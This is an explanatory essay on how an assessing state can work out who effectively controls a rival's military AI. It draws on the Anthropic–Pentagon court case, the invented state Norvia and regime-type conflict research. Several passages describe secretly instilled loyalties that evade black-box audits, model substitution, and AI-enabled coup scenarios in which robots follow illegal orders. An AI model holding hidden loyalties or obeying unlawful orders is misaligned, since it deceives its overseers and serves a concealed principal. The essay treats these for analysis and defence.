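# Whom a rival state's AI answers to, and why adversaries care

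## What it means for a state's AI to answer to someone

An artificial intelligence (AI) system answers to a person or body whose orders it will follow. Governments now use such systems for military work, including sorting intelligence, planning operations and drawing up lists of targets. A system that always obeys can alarm a neighbouring country, because its obedience does not settle whose orders it follows. Much of the public worry is instead about systems that disobey. Whom a system answers to is a question partly for AI research, which studies how to make a system do what people want, and partly for political science, which studies who gives the orders in different kinds of state. It matters most to an assessing state, meaning one that has to judge the threat from a rival's AI, usually from outside and with poor information.

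### Principals and alignment

In economics, a principal is someone who hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do with managers. Problems arise when the agent wants something different or knows things the principal can't check. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI, with a human as the principal and the machine as the agent. The principal of a state's AI is the person or body whose instructions and interests the AI exists to serve. The AI is aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends, whether or not the principal means well.

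Suppose that four countries own copies of a military planning system that reads intelligence reports, fuel stocks and ship positions, and drafts options for an operation. (Such a system is plausible, since *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, lists operational planning among the reported uses of Claude, the American company Anthropic's model family, in US defence and national security agencies.) The copies are equally reliable and differ only in whom their builders trained them to obey. The head of government in each country asks its copy to draft a blockade of the island across the strait, to begin in ten days, and to show the plan to nobody else.

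The first country's system answers to a president who rules alone, so it drafts the plan and sends it to him. The second country's system answers to a politburo, the top committee of a ruling party, so it sends a request from any one member, even the most senior, to the rest of the committee before it starts drafting. The third country's system answers to the general staff, the senior officers who run the armed forces. It gives the head of government nothing unless the generals agree, but the generals could order the same plan without him. In the fourth country, a statute requires the legislature's consent to a blockade, so the system declines the request until the legislature consents.

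All four systems are perfectly aligned, yet the people on the island face four quite different dangers. Calling a system "aligned" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. LaCroix argues more generally that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. His usage is a little wider than the one here, since he would call a system misaligned if it performed superbly but served one group at the expense of others. In the narrower sense, that system is aligned and the problem lies with its principal. The narrower sense suits an assessing state better because it separates the question of whether a system works from the question of whom it works for.

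Other writers use "alignment" even more broadly. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and only the last requires a system to tell right from wrong. A defence ministry that announces an "aligned" AI could mean any of the four. A system aligned with instructions or intentions would plan an unprovoked blockade if ordered to.

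The declared principal of a state's AI is the one named in laws, doctrine and published rules. The effective principal is whoever can in practice train the system, instruct it, change it or shut it down, and have it obey. The two can differ. Suppose that the fourth country's statute is genuine, but a small office in the president's palace holds the only credentials for retraining the model. The law is still the declared principal, but the effective principal is that office, or whoever can fire its staff. Even without such an office, people have to interpret the law and instruct the system, so a system that answers to the law answers in practice to its interpreters. The model may also have a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition to favour a particular person or group that somebody has concealed from everyone else.

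### Four principals, and a company

The four main principals a state's AI might answer to are a supreme leader, a ruling party, the military and constitutional institutions, and each corresponds to a kind of state. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments and force, and no body can reliably remove him. In a party regime, the ruling party's elite can constrain or remove the leader. In a junta, a group of officers rules together and can constrain or remove its own head. In a constitutional state, courts, a legislature and elections bind whoever governs and can remove them from office.

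Real states mix these arrangements. A party leader can fill the politburo with his own people until it no longer dares to outvote him, turning a party regime into something close to personal rule. An elected government may coexist with an army it can't dismiss. Even a plainly constitutional state can build machines that answer to two authorities. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, includes a scenario in which officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. The scenario is invented, but this kind of ambiguity is ordinary. The US constitution, for example, makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare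 war.

The company that builds the AI may be a fifth controller. The US government and Anthropic have spent much of 2026 in court over a closely related question. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s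 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court's reasons bear directly on what an effective principal is. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, with some disapproval, that the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that the statute required malicious intent, which nobody had shown. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The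 acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, welcomed that decision in a post reproduced by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

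An outside analyst could take some useful questions from the ruling, whatever its legal merits: who trained the model, who can update it, and whose terms of use could obstruct an operation. By those tests, Anthropic had some control. But the government could remove the company, and by then it had other suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of firms that may run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, on its most secret networks from one to eight. A company's veto matters most when the state can't buy an equivalent model elsewhere. A state assessing a rival's AI would have to give the company more weight if it had the country's only good model or if its owner was close to the ruler.

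### Why a rival cares who the principal is

Analysts judge a threat by both what a rival can do and what it wants to do. France has the nuclear weapons to destroy Madrid, but Spain doesn't treat France as a threat because hardly anyone there believes a French president wants to use them. A rival's AI adds to its capability no matter who controls the AI. Who controls it matters mainly for judging what the rival wants to do.

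Whom a state's AI answers to affects the intentions behind its use, because a leader, a party, an officer corps and a legislature may want different things from it. A ruler who fears for his own survival may find a foreign crisis useful even when his country as a whole gains nothing from one. The nearest thing to evidence here is political scientists' data on the conflict records of different regimes. Whom the AI answers to also affects how well an outsider can predict its next orders. When a committee has to agree, outsiders have more people to study, more meetings to hear about, and usually more time. If one man decides, they need to know what he intends, which he may not have settled himself.

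How long the control will last also matters, because a promise from today's principal is only as reliable as his control of the AI. A personal ruler can die suddenly, and his rivals may then fight over the credentials. A politburo replaces its members a few at a time. A statute stays in force after the people who wrote it are gone, until someone with enough votes or soldiers changes it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the clearest argument for the view that it matters little whom a rival state's AI answers to. Its subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone could speed up all its military research at once, and might find ways to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down missiles in flight, so that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer deterred it. Everyone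 would be in danger if that state lost control of the AI, and its rivals' survival would depend on its will even if it kept control. Other states would therefore try to disable the project first, whoever gave the orders in the rival capital. They would use spying and covert sabotage and, if those failed, open cyberattacks or even strikes on datacentres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

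This argument is hard to rebut for an AI that could decide a war. Few governments would stake their survival on a neighbour's good intentions, which can change faster than an arsenal. But much military AI will not be that decisive, and the argument does not cover it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat the controller as relevant. They concede that their form of deterrence requires destabilising capabilities to stay with "rational actors", and they want to keep advanced chips from rogue regimes and terrorists partly because such actors are less predictable. So even if a decisive AI is a threat whoever controls it, the controller affects whether threats and bargains will keep that AI in check.

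### What the systems do now

An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most of their documents, as ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains. In a Pentagon strategy, the phrase may therefore refer to simple software, such as a tool that tidies spreadsheets, and it doesn't have the meaning that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give it.

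The most serious use so far has been targeting. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform from Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude and Maven together generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. They doubt that the Pentagon can properly test the AI it deploys. On HalluLens, a benchmark for made-up answers, leading models gave false replies to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from the spring of 2025, so newer models may do better. A second worry, that officers tend to defer to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates, applies to accurate models too.

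Most of the rest is staff work. During the same war, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 AI tools in two weeks. One of them summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had kept four or five people busy for hours. An official gave this account to DefenseScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* repeats it but cautions that no second outlet has confirmed the number. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the lead of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force says his team worked with soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division to build an AI agent (a program that carries out a chain of steps by itself) that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. All these examples are American, and a rival's forces may be well behind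 or, in some kinds of work, ahead.

The US Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions make decisions when they are short of resources and out of contact with their commanders, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty that cites a US audit office study. When contact is lost, the system can only follow what its makers built in and what the marines beside it type, so someone has to decide in advance whose instructions take priority.

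Several of the arguments about principals already apply to tools of this kind. An analyst can ask who trains and updates a rival's planning system, whether a leader acts too fast on its advice, and what a party, an army or a court does with it. The arguments about coups, a single decisive AI, and machines that keep obeying a dead or deposed leader are about future systems. Forethought says that AI could add notably to the risk of a coup only with capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, and that the danger from loyal machines also depends on governments and armies replacing people with them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this replacement has advanced less. In the targeting and staff work above, the AI sorts, drafts and recommends, and human officers still decide what to do with the result.

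## How to work out who controls a rival's AI

The most useful thing to know about a rival's AI is whose order it would follow if two people in the rival's government gave it opposite ones. An assessing state can rarely find this out directly, but it can ask who holds six powers over the system, called the points of control: setting the rules and choosing the data for its training, keeping the model and its computers, giving it instructions, reading the logs of what it has done, shutting it down or retraining it, and replacing the people who hold the other five powers. If one body holds all six, that body is the effective principal. More often several people share them, and the effective principal is whoever would win a dispute among them.

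Political scientists have had a similar problem measuring the power of dictators, who don't disclose how much they have. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, measure a leader's personal power with ten narrow questions, such as whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee, whether that committee is a rubber stamp, and whether he personally controls the security apparatus. Researchers answer from the historical record, and a statistical procedure combines the answers into one index. The method suits AI because each question is about something that somebody could have seen. Who appointed the last three heads of a country's military computing centre is a question with a definite answer, even if it's hard to get, whereas people asked if the country is a one-man dictatorship are likely to answer from a general impression.

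An analyst should not copy all of their method. Once a leader has done something on the list, such as jailing senior officers without a fair trial, the researchers count it for every later year of his rule. That is reasonable in a historical comparison, but an analyst tracking a current regime also needs to notice when a leader loses a power. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate dimensions, each of which can change during one regime. An assessment of who controls a rival's AI can therefore go out of date without any change in the law.

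### The six points of control

**Training.** Whoever sets the training rules decides whom the model will treat as its superior. Some developers publish these rules in a document called a model specification. Forethought would like every developer to do so, with redacted versions for military systems. A published specification is good evidence of what a state wants others to believe about its AI, but weaker evidence of how the AI behaves, because the developers may have trained the model on a different document or trained it badly on this one. In a military system, the passage on whose orders take priority may well be redacted too.

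Procurement notices are often more revealing, since a buyer has to tell suppliers what he wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for help with planning commanders' responses to major events at home and abroad. Such requests can show who is meant to use a system, but not whether somebody above that user can override him.

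The collection also contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Most of the contracts were small and due within months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems. The notices are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check how the researchers read them. Notices of contracts already awarded also give the supplier's name, and CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) points to a companion study of 2,857 of them. The suppliers matter because some may keep the ability to train or update what they sell. Beijing has been encouraging the PLA to work more closely with civilian firms, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

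**Custody.** A model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run a copy. Big datacentres are hard to hide from satellites. Building contracts may show who paid for one, and uniforms at the gate may show who guards it. But the building's owner may not hold the credentials that unlock the model. Running a model also takes far fewer computers than training it, so a second copy could run in a basement, undetected by satellites.

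**Instructions.** Laws and military doctrine usually name somebody who may give the AI orders. They are the easiest evidence to find, but a state can easily write rules it doesn't follow. Military exercises are better evidence, because an observer may be able to work out which headquarters acted first and whom the others waited for. However, staff officers script exercises, sometimes with foreign viewers in mind, and rarely include a disagreement between the minister and the leader. Ordinary operations have the same weakness. On most days the AI's declared principal and its effective one want the same thing, so an observer can't tell which of them it is obeying. An analyst can therefore learn more from one real disagreement between them than from a year of routine operations.

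**Logs.** Whoever can read the full logs knows what everyone else has asked the AI to do. He can catch a general planning something on his own, and if he can edit the logs, he can hide his own plans. Few outsiders have seen how any state handles such logs, but North Korea offers a comparison from before AI. According to the research site North Korea Leadership Watch, its internal security services report on one another through a party department and Kim Jong Un's private office, the Personal Secretariat. 38 North's *On a Mission From General Affairs Department* (2026) describes how the party's General Affairs Department gathers reports from across the regime, keeps the archives and helps set the agendas of top meetings.

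Reading a leader's reports does not make someone the principal, though. Kim had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed in December 2013. In May of that year, a growing number of North Korea specialists in Seoul had believed that Jang saw most of the reports meant for Kim. ICAS's *Current Political Dynamics Inside North Korea* gives their view that Jang could decide the order in which Kim got the papers but could not alter them.

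Evidence about who reads what comes mostly from people who have left. For Kim Jong Un's father, Kim Jong Il, the Wilson Center's *Understanding the North Korean Regime* lists witnesses including his eldest son, his sister-in-law, two close advisers, a South Korean film couple and a Japanese sushi chef. Such witnesses have often seen a lot, but they may guess at what they didn't see or tell their hosts what the hosts want to hear. Their knowledge also goes out of date, which can happen quickly with software because an administrator can change access to a log in an afternoon.

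**Shutdown and retraining.** Whoever can shut an AI down has a veto, but whoever can retrain it has more power, because they can change whom it obeys. An outsider might notice a sudden outage, a new version released soon after a political crisis, or a contract for the devices that store the credentials. Purges are another clue. If the AI refuses an order and the head of the computing centre then disappears from public life, it's worth finding out who dismissed him. A purge is easy to misread, however. It proves that the leader could remove the man at that time, but the leader may have acted out of fear of him, and may have had less control beforehand than it seemed.

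**Replacement.** Whoever can dismiss the holders of the other powers can usually make them do what he wants. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) summarises the observable signs of personal rule in a dictatorship as whether the leader controls major appointments in the party and security services, commands these bodies himself, and created them. Of the four questions most closely tied to the overall score in Song and Wright's index, two are about appointments: whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, and whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee. The other two are whether that committee is a rubber stamp and whether he controls the security apparatus. An analyst who has time to investigate only one point of control should probably choose this one. The exception is a crisis that lasts minutes, when the person who holds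 the credentials may matter more than the person who could dismiss him later.

Appointments are also relatively easy to see, because governments announce them. In April 2026, North Korea Leadership Watch reported that Pak Jong Chon, a senior military figure, had moved to the Personal Secretariat. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service has used state media and other public information to trace an informal network around Choe Ryong Hae, a powerful ally of the Kim family. According to Radio Free Asia (2025), the service counted three leading military men in his circle. This is useful, but men who rise together may be a faction or may simply be good at the same job. Their careers also don't show whom they would obey if Choe and Kim disagreed.

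The written rules for replacement also matter if people follow them. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* contrasts two states. In one, presidents regularly filled the main cabinet posts and seldom reshuffled the vice-president, so there was a clear successor. In the other, Sékou Touré's Guinea, the constitution set out no clear succession procedure. A rule that people have followed several times when it was inconvenient is much better evidence than one that nobody has yet had a reason to break.

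### Working through an invented state

Suppose a country called Norvia uses an AI to plan operations and direct some of its drones. By law, the AI answers to the Ministry of Defence. Norvia's leader also has a private office of about forty people, called the Bureau of Correspondence. The state budget lists it among minor services. After a year's work, analysts in a neighbouring state have the following evidence.

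| Point of control | Holder according to the law | What the analysts found | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The ministry's AI directorate | The published rules put the ministry's orders first, but two of the five officials who approve changes came from the bureau | Unclear |
| Custody | The ministry's computing centre | The leader's own guard regiment took over the inner gate in spring | Probably the bureau |
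| Instructions | The minister | In an autumn exercise, the drones stayed on the ground for 40 minutes after the minister's order, until the bureau's chief arrived | Probably the bureau |
| Logs | The ministry's inspectors | An engineer who left says that the bureau gets the full logs every night and the inspectors get a summary | The bureau, on one man's word |
| Shutdown and retraining | The minister and the chief of staff, jointly | A procurement notice for devices that store credentials gives the bureau as the delivery address | Probably the bureau |
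| Replacement | Parliament confirms the minister | Norvia has had three ministers in four years and one bureau chief in eleven, and the leader chose them all | The leader |

The declared principal under Norvia's laws is the ministry, but the other evidence points to the bureau. The bureau's chief probably isn't the effective principal, though, because the leader can dismiss him. The best reading is that the AI answers to the leader, who controls it through the bureau. This would change if the chief became too dangerous to dismiss, and the only sign might be that he kept his job after an open quarrel with the leader.

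Each finding has a possible innocent explanation. The guards may have moved after a burglary, the exercise script may have included a delay, and the ministry's loading bay may have been closed. To judge how confident to be, the analysts can estimate how much more likely each finding would be if the bureau controlled the AI than if the ministry did. The law naming the ministry would be the same in both cases, so it should not change the odds. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds. She thinks the delivery address is three times as likely if the bureau is in control, and the delay in the exercise and the engineer's story are each twice as likely. Multiplying gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the odds are 12 to 1 for the bureau, a probability of about 92 per cent.

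That multiplication works only if the findings are independent. If the engineer had read about the exercise in a newspaper and shaped his story to fit, his testimony would add nothing, and the odds would fall to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If it then turned out that the bureau accepts parcels for half the government, the delivery address would add nothing either. She would be left with 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, which is too low for a confident briefing. All these numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows which finding the conclusion depends on most, and therefore which one to check again.

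An open disagreement would be better evidence than any of this. Suppose the minister publicly orders a drone patrol home while the leader is abroad, and the drones stay out until the leader returns and repeats the order. This would be hard to explain if the ministry were in control. The neighbour would then have good reason to discount the minister's assurances and pay more attention to the leader's travel, health and mood.

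### Why testing the model does not settle the matter

A foreign state will rarely have access to a rival's military model, which is the first of several problems with testing the AI directly. With access, an analyst could give it conflicting orders from a minister and a president and see which it obeys. The state may be able to use a civilian version from the same developer, but the military one may have had different training and work under different instructions.

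Even a stolen copy of the model may not match the one in use, because the rival could retrain the model the week after the theft. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry in *AI Integrity* that an attacker might replace an approved model with an altered one without its operators noticing. If operators can run the wrong model without knowing it, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be sure that its copy matches the one in use.

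Testing a model may also fail to show who controls it. Many military systems will probably obey whoever presents valid credentials, so an analyst could study such a model for years without learning whether the person who holds them works in the ministry or the palace. That depends on the people and machines around the model, so the six questions are a better way to find out.

A rival's AI may also have a hidden loyalty. Investigators can test a model from outside, by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, but Banerjee and Aarne consider this inadequate for national security. Examining the model's weights often works better, but a leading model may have trillions of them, so a thorough search is expensive and may still fail. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits without inside access largely miss a narrow hidden loyalty, while checks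 of the training data do better. A foreign state will probably have only outside access, if any.

It is uncertain how likely hidden loyalties are in practice. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the ability to scheme persistently on somebody's behalf, but expect that this could change soon. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected it to become easier as AI took over more of AI research. Forethought mainly suspects the leaders of AI projects. If one of them instilled a secret loyalty, the rival's own government might not know whom its AI really served, and even an honest, well-informed defector from the ministry could be completely wrong about it.

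So analysts should take it seriously when a test finds a hidden loyalty, but barely change their minds when it finds nothing. It is more useful to ask who had the opportunity to create one, which leads back to the people with power over training and updates.

### What defenders propose, and what a foreigner could check

Researchers have proposed safeguards that would let a government trust its own AI. Each would also help a foreign state that could see it working.

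Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record where their training data came from and every change made to it, in storage that nobody can secretly alter. Forethought proposes that outside auditors examine the data, the weights, the training code and the history of changes to that code. These records would be the best evidence of how a model came to obey a particular person, but they would also contain many military secrets, so a rival is unlikely to hand them over. A foreign state could check whether the law requires such records and whether anyone has the job of inspecting them, but it could hardly check whether the records are true. Even friendly auditors would have trouble, because training is partly random and repeating a run may not produce the same model.

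The auditors are easier to investigate than the records. It may be public who they are, who appoints them and who pays them. The best sign of independence is that they once blocked or delayed something the leader wanted and kept their jobs. Having several auditors helps if they answer to different people, but auditors who all owe their posts to one man are unlikely to disagree with him. Forethought also warns that auditors may miss what they are looking for if their AI tools are much weaker than the developer's.

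A third proposal is to take a digital fingerprint of the model. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from the model's file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. Forethought suggests keeping copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that operators regularly compare the model in use with the approved one. If a rival published the fingerprint of its approved model, a foreign state could check whether a stolen copy was that model. A match would not show that the approved model was the one in use, or that it had the loyalty the rival declared.

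Both sets of proposals also call for more than one person to approve important steps. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to sign off before a new model goes into use, and Forethought wants military commands arranged so that no one person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. A state could go further and give two bodies joint custody of the credentials, so that neither could retrain the model without the other. This is perhaps the most useful safeguard for a foreign analyst because she can look at the appointments. In Norvia, the minister and the chief of staff jointly control retraining on paper. If the leader chooses both of them and can dismiss both, requiring both to approve gives little protection. It gives much more if one of them answers to a court or to a rival faction of the party. It is harder to work out what happens to joint custody when a leader dies.

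Finally, a government can buy from several suppliers, so that a fault or hidden loyalty in one company's model doesn't affect every system. Contract award notices make this one of the easier claims to check from abroad, at least for unclassified work. But products that appear separate may run on the same underlying model.

Forethought designed its proposals for democracies, and it admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to seizing power, so they deserve less weight as evidence in a personalist regime. Any state will also limit what it shows inspectors, because an inspector who learns enough to confirm who controls a military AI may also learn enough to attack it. A rival could therefore refuse an inspection even if it has nothing to hide about its chain of command.

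### Common errors

The first error is to trust the organisation chart. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea's Power Structure*, policy in North Korea comes chiefly from the ruling party's Central Committee and three bodies beneath it. Levi's (2019) *A historical approach to the leadership of the Organisation and Guidance Department* assumes instead that people tied to the Kim family rule together with that department and the Personal Secretariat. Song and Wright note that several datasets class the country as a one-party or civilian dictatorship because of features such as its ruling party and civilian leader. Their own index shows a highly personal regime, in which Kim Il Sung, the first leader, gained control of the army and then of the party, without having to abolish the party. The names on a chart can be unhelpful too. According to North Korea Leadership Watch,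 offices that reported to Kim Jong Il or his secretariat often had dull general titles such as "5th Section".

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Once they have learned to distrust organisation charts, they may suspect that a secret palace office controls every ministry. Some ministries really are in charge, and most leaders are too busy to supervise a computing centre. The claim that a private office is in control is justified only when it explains the evidence better than the official account does.

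Analysts also tend to assume that a rival's government works like their own. An American might take China's defence ministry for the equivalent of the Pentagon, though the PLA takes its orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. He might also assume that an army buys planning software to help officers it already trusts. But Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values such software partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps, which could be a reason to give those officers less discretion. A Chinese analyst could similarly assume that an American AI company must do whatever the president wants, which Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon contradicts.

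The signs of personal control also differ between kinds of state. Frantz and colleagues note that elected leaders seldom create their own security forces, though dictators often do. An analyst who looks for such a force in a democracy will usually find nothing and may be wrongly reassured. Frantz and colleagues instead look at the leader's relationship with his party. In their index of democracies from 1991 to 2020, one of the most informative signs was whether the leader had created the party that first brought him to power, which is easy to observe before he takes office. This sign isn't specific to AI, but when it is present, analysts have reason to look more closely at whom the leader appoints to run the state's AI.

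The last error is to treat propaganda as evidence of who controls the AI. State television might show a leader giving an order to an AI while generals take notes, but the scene would look much the same whether he controlled the system or was only visiting. Regimes have reasons both to overstate and to understate a leader's control. A leader may want his generals to think that nothing happens without his approval, while a government that wants to calm its neighbours may talk a great deal about committees and safeguards. Frantz and colleagues include a measure of how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinary, but they warn that it partly reflects propaganda and that some users may want to leave it out. An analyst of AI should be at least as careful with official claims, and give more weight to budgets, guard rosters and dismissals, which officials produce mainly for their own use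 and would find hard to fake for years.

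## How states have behaved under a leader, a party, an army or a constitution

An analyst who has a view about who controls a rival's AI also needs to estimate how likely that controller is to attack. There is no record yet of wars started by states whose AIs answered to different principals, but there is a long one of leaders, parties, juntas and elected governments commanding human armies. In the second half of the twentieth century, states under one unchecked leader started more military disputes than comparable democracies did, while states under a civilian elite that could remove its leader did not. This is enough for a first estimate, though it is weaker evidence about great powers and major wars.

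### Weeks's study of dictatorships

For a long time, researchers who studied war mostly compared democracies with all other states, which put Tsarist Russia, communist China and Somalia in one category. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks asked whether some dictatorships start more military disputes than others, and why. She sorted dictatorships by whether the leader faced a domestic audience, meaning insiders who could punish or remove him, and by whether the rulers were civilians or military officers.

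Weeks divides regimes into four types. Two are party regimes, which she calls machines (after party machines, not computers), and juntas. The other two are personalist regimes, led by either a boss, who is a civilian, or a strongman, who comes from the military.

Weeks expected machines, in which a civilian elite can remove the leader, to start no more disputes than democracies. Members of that elite suffer if a war goes badly, so the leader has a reason to avoid fights he might lose. She expected more disputes from juntas, because the officers who can remove the leader are trained to see force as a normal tool of policy and to distrust diplomacy. She also expected more from bosses and strongmen, who have no such group to fear. The struggle for personal power also tends to select ambitious men who are used to violence.

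Weeks identified personalist regimes using historical data collected by Barbara Geddes, another political scientist. Weeks's index of personalism is the share of "yes" answers to eight questions about how free the leader is from constraints, much like the ten questions that Song and Wright use. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so the exact dividing line does not matter much.

Each row of her conflict data covers an ordered pair of countries in one year, from the end of the Second World War to the end of the 1990s. Iraq facing Kuwait in 1990 is one row, and Kuwait facing Iraq is another. The outcome is dispute initiation, which means being the first of the two to threaten, display or use military force. She then used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

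log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × regime + c × other factors

Here p is the chance that the first country starts a dispute with the second that year, and p / (1 − p) is that chance expressed as odds. The number b measures how much the first country's regime changes those odds. If b were 0.7 for bosses, a boss would have about twice a democracy's odds of starting a dispute when the other factors are equal. Those factors include the balance of military power, alliances, trade and distance. Weeks also ran versions with fixed effects, which compare each pair of countries only with itself at other times, so permanent features such as a shared border cannot explain the result.

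Weeks later extended the work in a book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) debate the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, which includes replies from Weeks. The table combines the book's main results on disputes with reviewer Alex Weisiger's count of how many years of rule each type contributes to the data.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Years of rule in the data | Dispute initiation compared with democracies |
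|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elite | 627 | No clear difference |
| Junta | Officers | 294 | Higher |
| Boss (civilian) | Nobody, reliably | 548 | Higher |
| Strongman (military) | Nobody, reliably | 584 | Higher, and probably the highest |

Rates that are not adjusted for other factors show a similar but not identical pattern. *Checks and Balances*, an online teaching chapter that reuses Weeks's classification, finds that strongmen and bosses started disputes most often and democracies least often, with juntas and machines in between. So machines look as peaceful as democracies only after the adjustments. This is plausible because the machines include the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, large countries with many neighbours and many quarrels.

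Bosses and strongmen also lost more of the wars they entered, yet they were much more likely than other leaders to stay in office after a defeat. This fits Weeks's explanation, since a leader who expects to stay in power after losing a war has less reason to avoid a risky one. Her examples include Stalin's invasion of Finland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Dictators may also take bad risks because their advisers tell them what they want to hear.

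### Revolutionaries and near-nuclear states

Many personalist rulers came to power in revolutions, so revolution could be the reason their states fight. In a later article, Weeks and Jeff Colgan tried to separate the effects of revolution and personalism. They found that personalism mainly makes a state more likely to start disputes, while revolution mainly makes it more likely to be the target of other states' disputes. Revolution also has an indirect effect, because it often brings a personalist dictator to power. A state assessing a rival that has recently had a revolution therefore has reason to be wary partly of its own behaviour, since it may be tempted to strike first at a government that had no plans to attack.

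Nuclear technology offers a rough test of what unchecked leaders do with a powerful new capability. A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. In one statistical study of 1945 to 2000, a state was latent if it had no bomb but ran at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing nuclear fuel. For an average pair of countries, latency raised the estimated chance that the first would start a dispute with the second in a given year from about 0.00015 to 0.00021, an increase of roughly 40 per cent.

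Most of that increase seems to come from personalist regimes. When the study added Weeks's index, the effect of latency grew with the leader's personal power, and it was statistically distinguishable from zero only where the index was above about 0.66. Personalist regimes were also more likely to have latency, with an estimated chance of 9.9 per cent, against 5.3 per cent for other regimes. The proposed explanation is that a leader who believes his nuclear potential will deter retaliation takes more risks, and that nobody in a personalist regime can challenge this belief. Saddam Hussein may have reasoned this way before he invaded Kuwait.

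A ruler who thinks his AI would win a war for him may likewise take risks he would once have avoided, whether or not he is right. But the nuclear result is fairly fragile. The threshold of 0.66 depends on a lenient standard of statistical significance, and in one of the study's own checks the main result narrowly missed even that standard. The threshold is also imprecise, because few regimes have scores near the middle of the index.

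### How far to trust the pattern

The causation could run the other way. If a dangerous border tends to bring strongmen to power, strongmen will have more disputes than other leaders even if they cause none of them. Weisiger thinks Weeks makes a reasonable case against this, but that nobody can completely rule it out. Fixed effects help with dangers that never change, such as a long border with an enemy, but not with a threat that grows, brings a general to power and then leads to war.

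This doubt matters less to an analyst who only wants a forecast, because strongmen in dangerous places would be worth worrying about either way. It matters more to an analyst asking what would happen if control of the AI passed from the party to the leader. If the dangerous border, rather than the leader, caused the disputes, the transfer might change very little.

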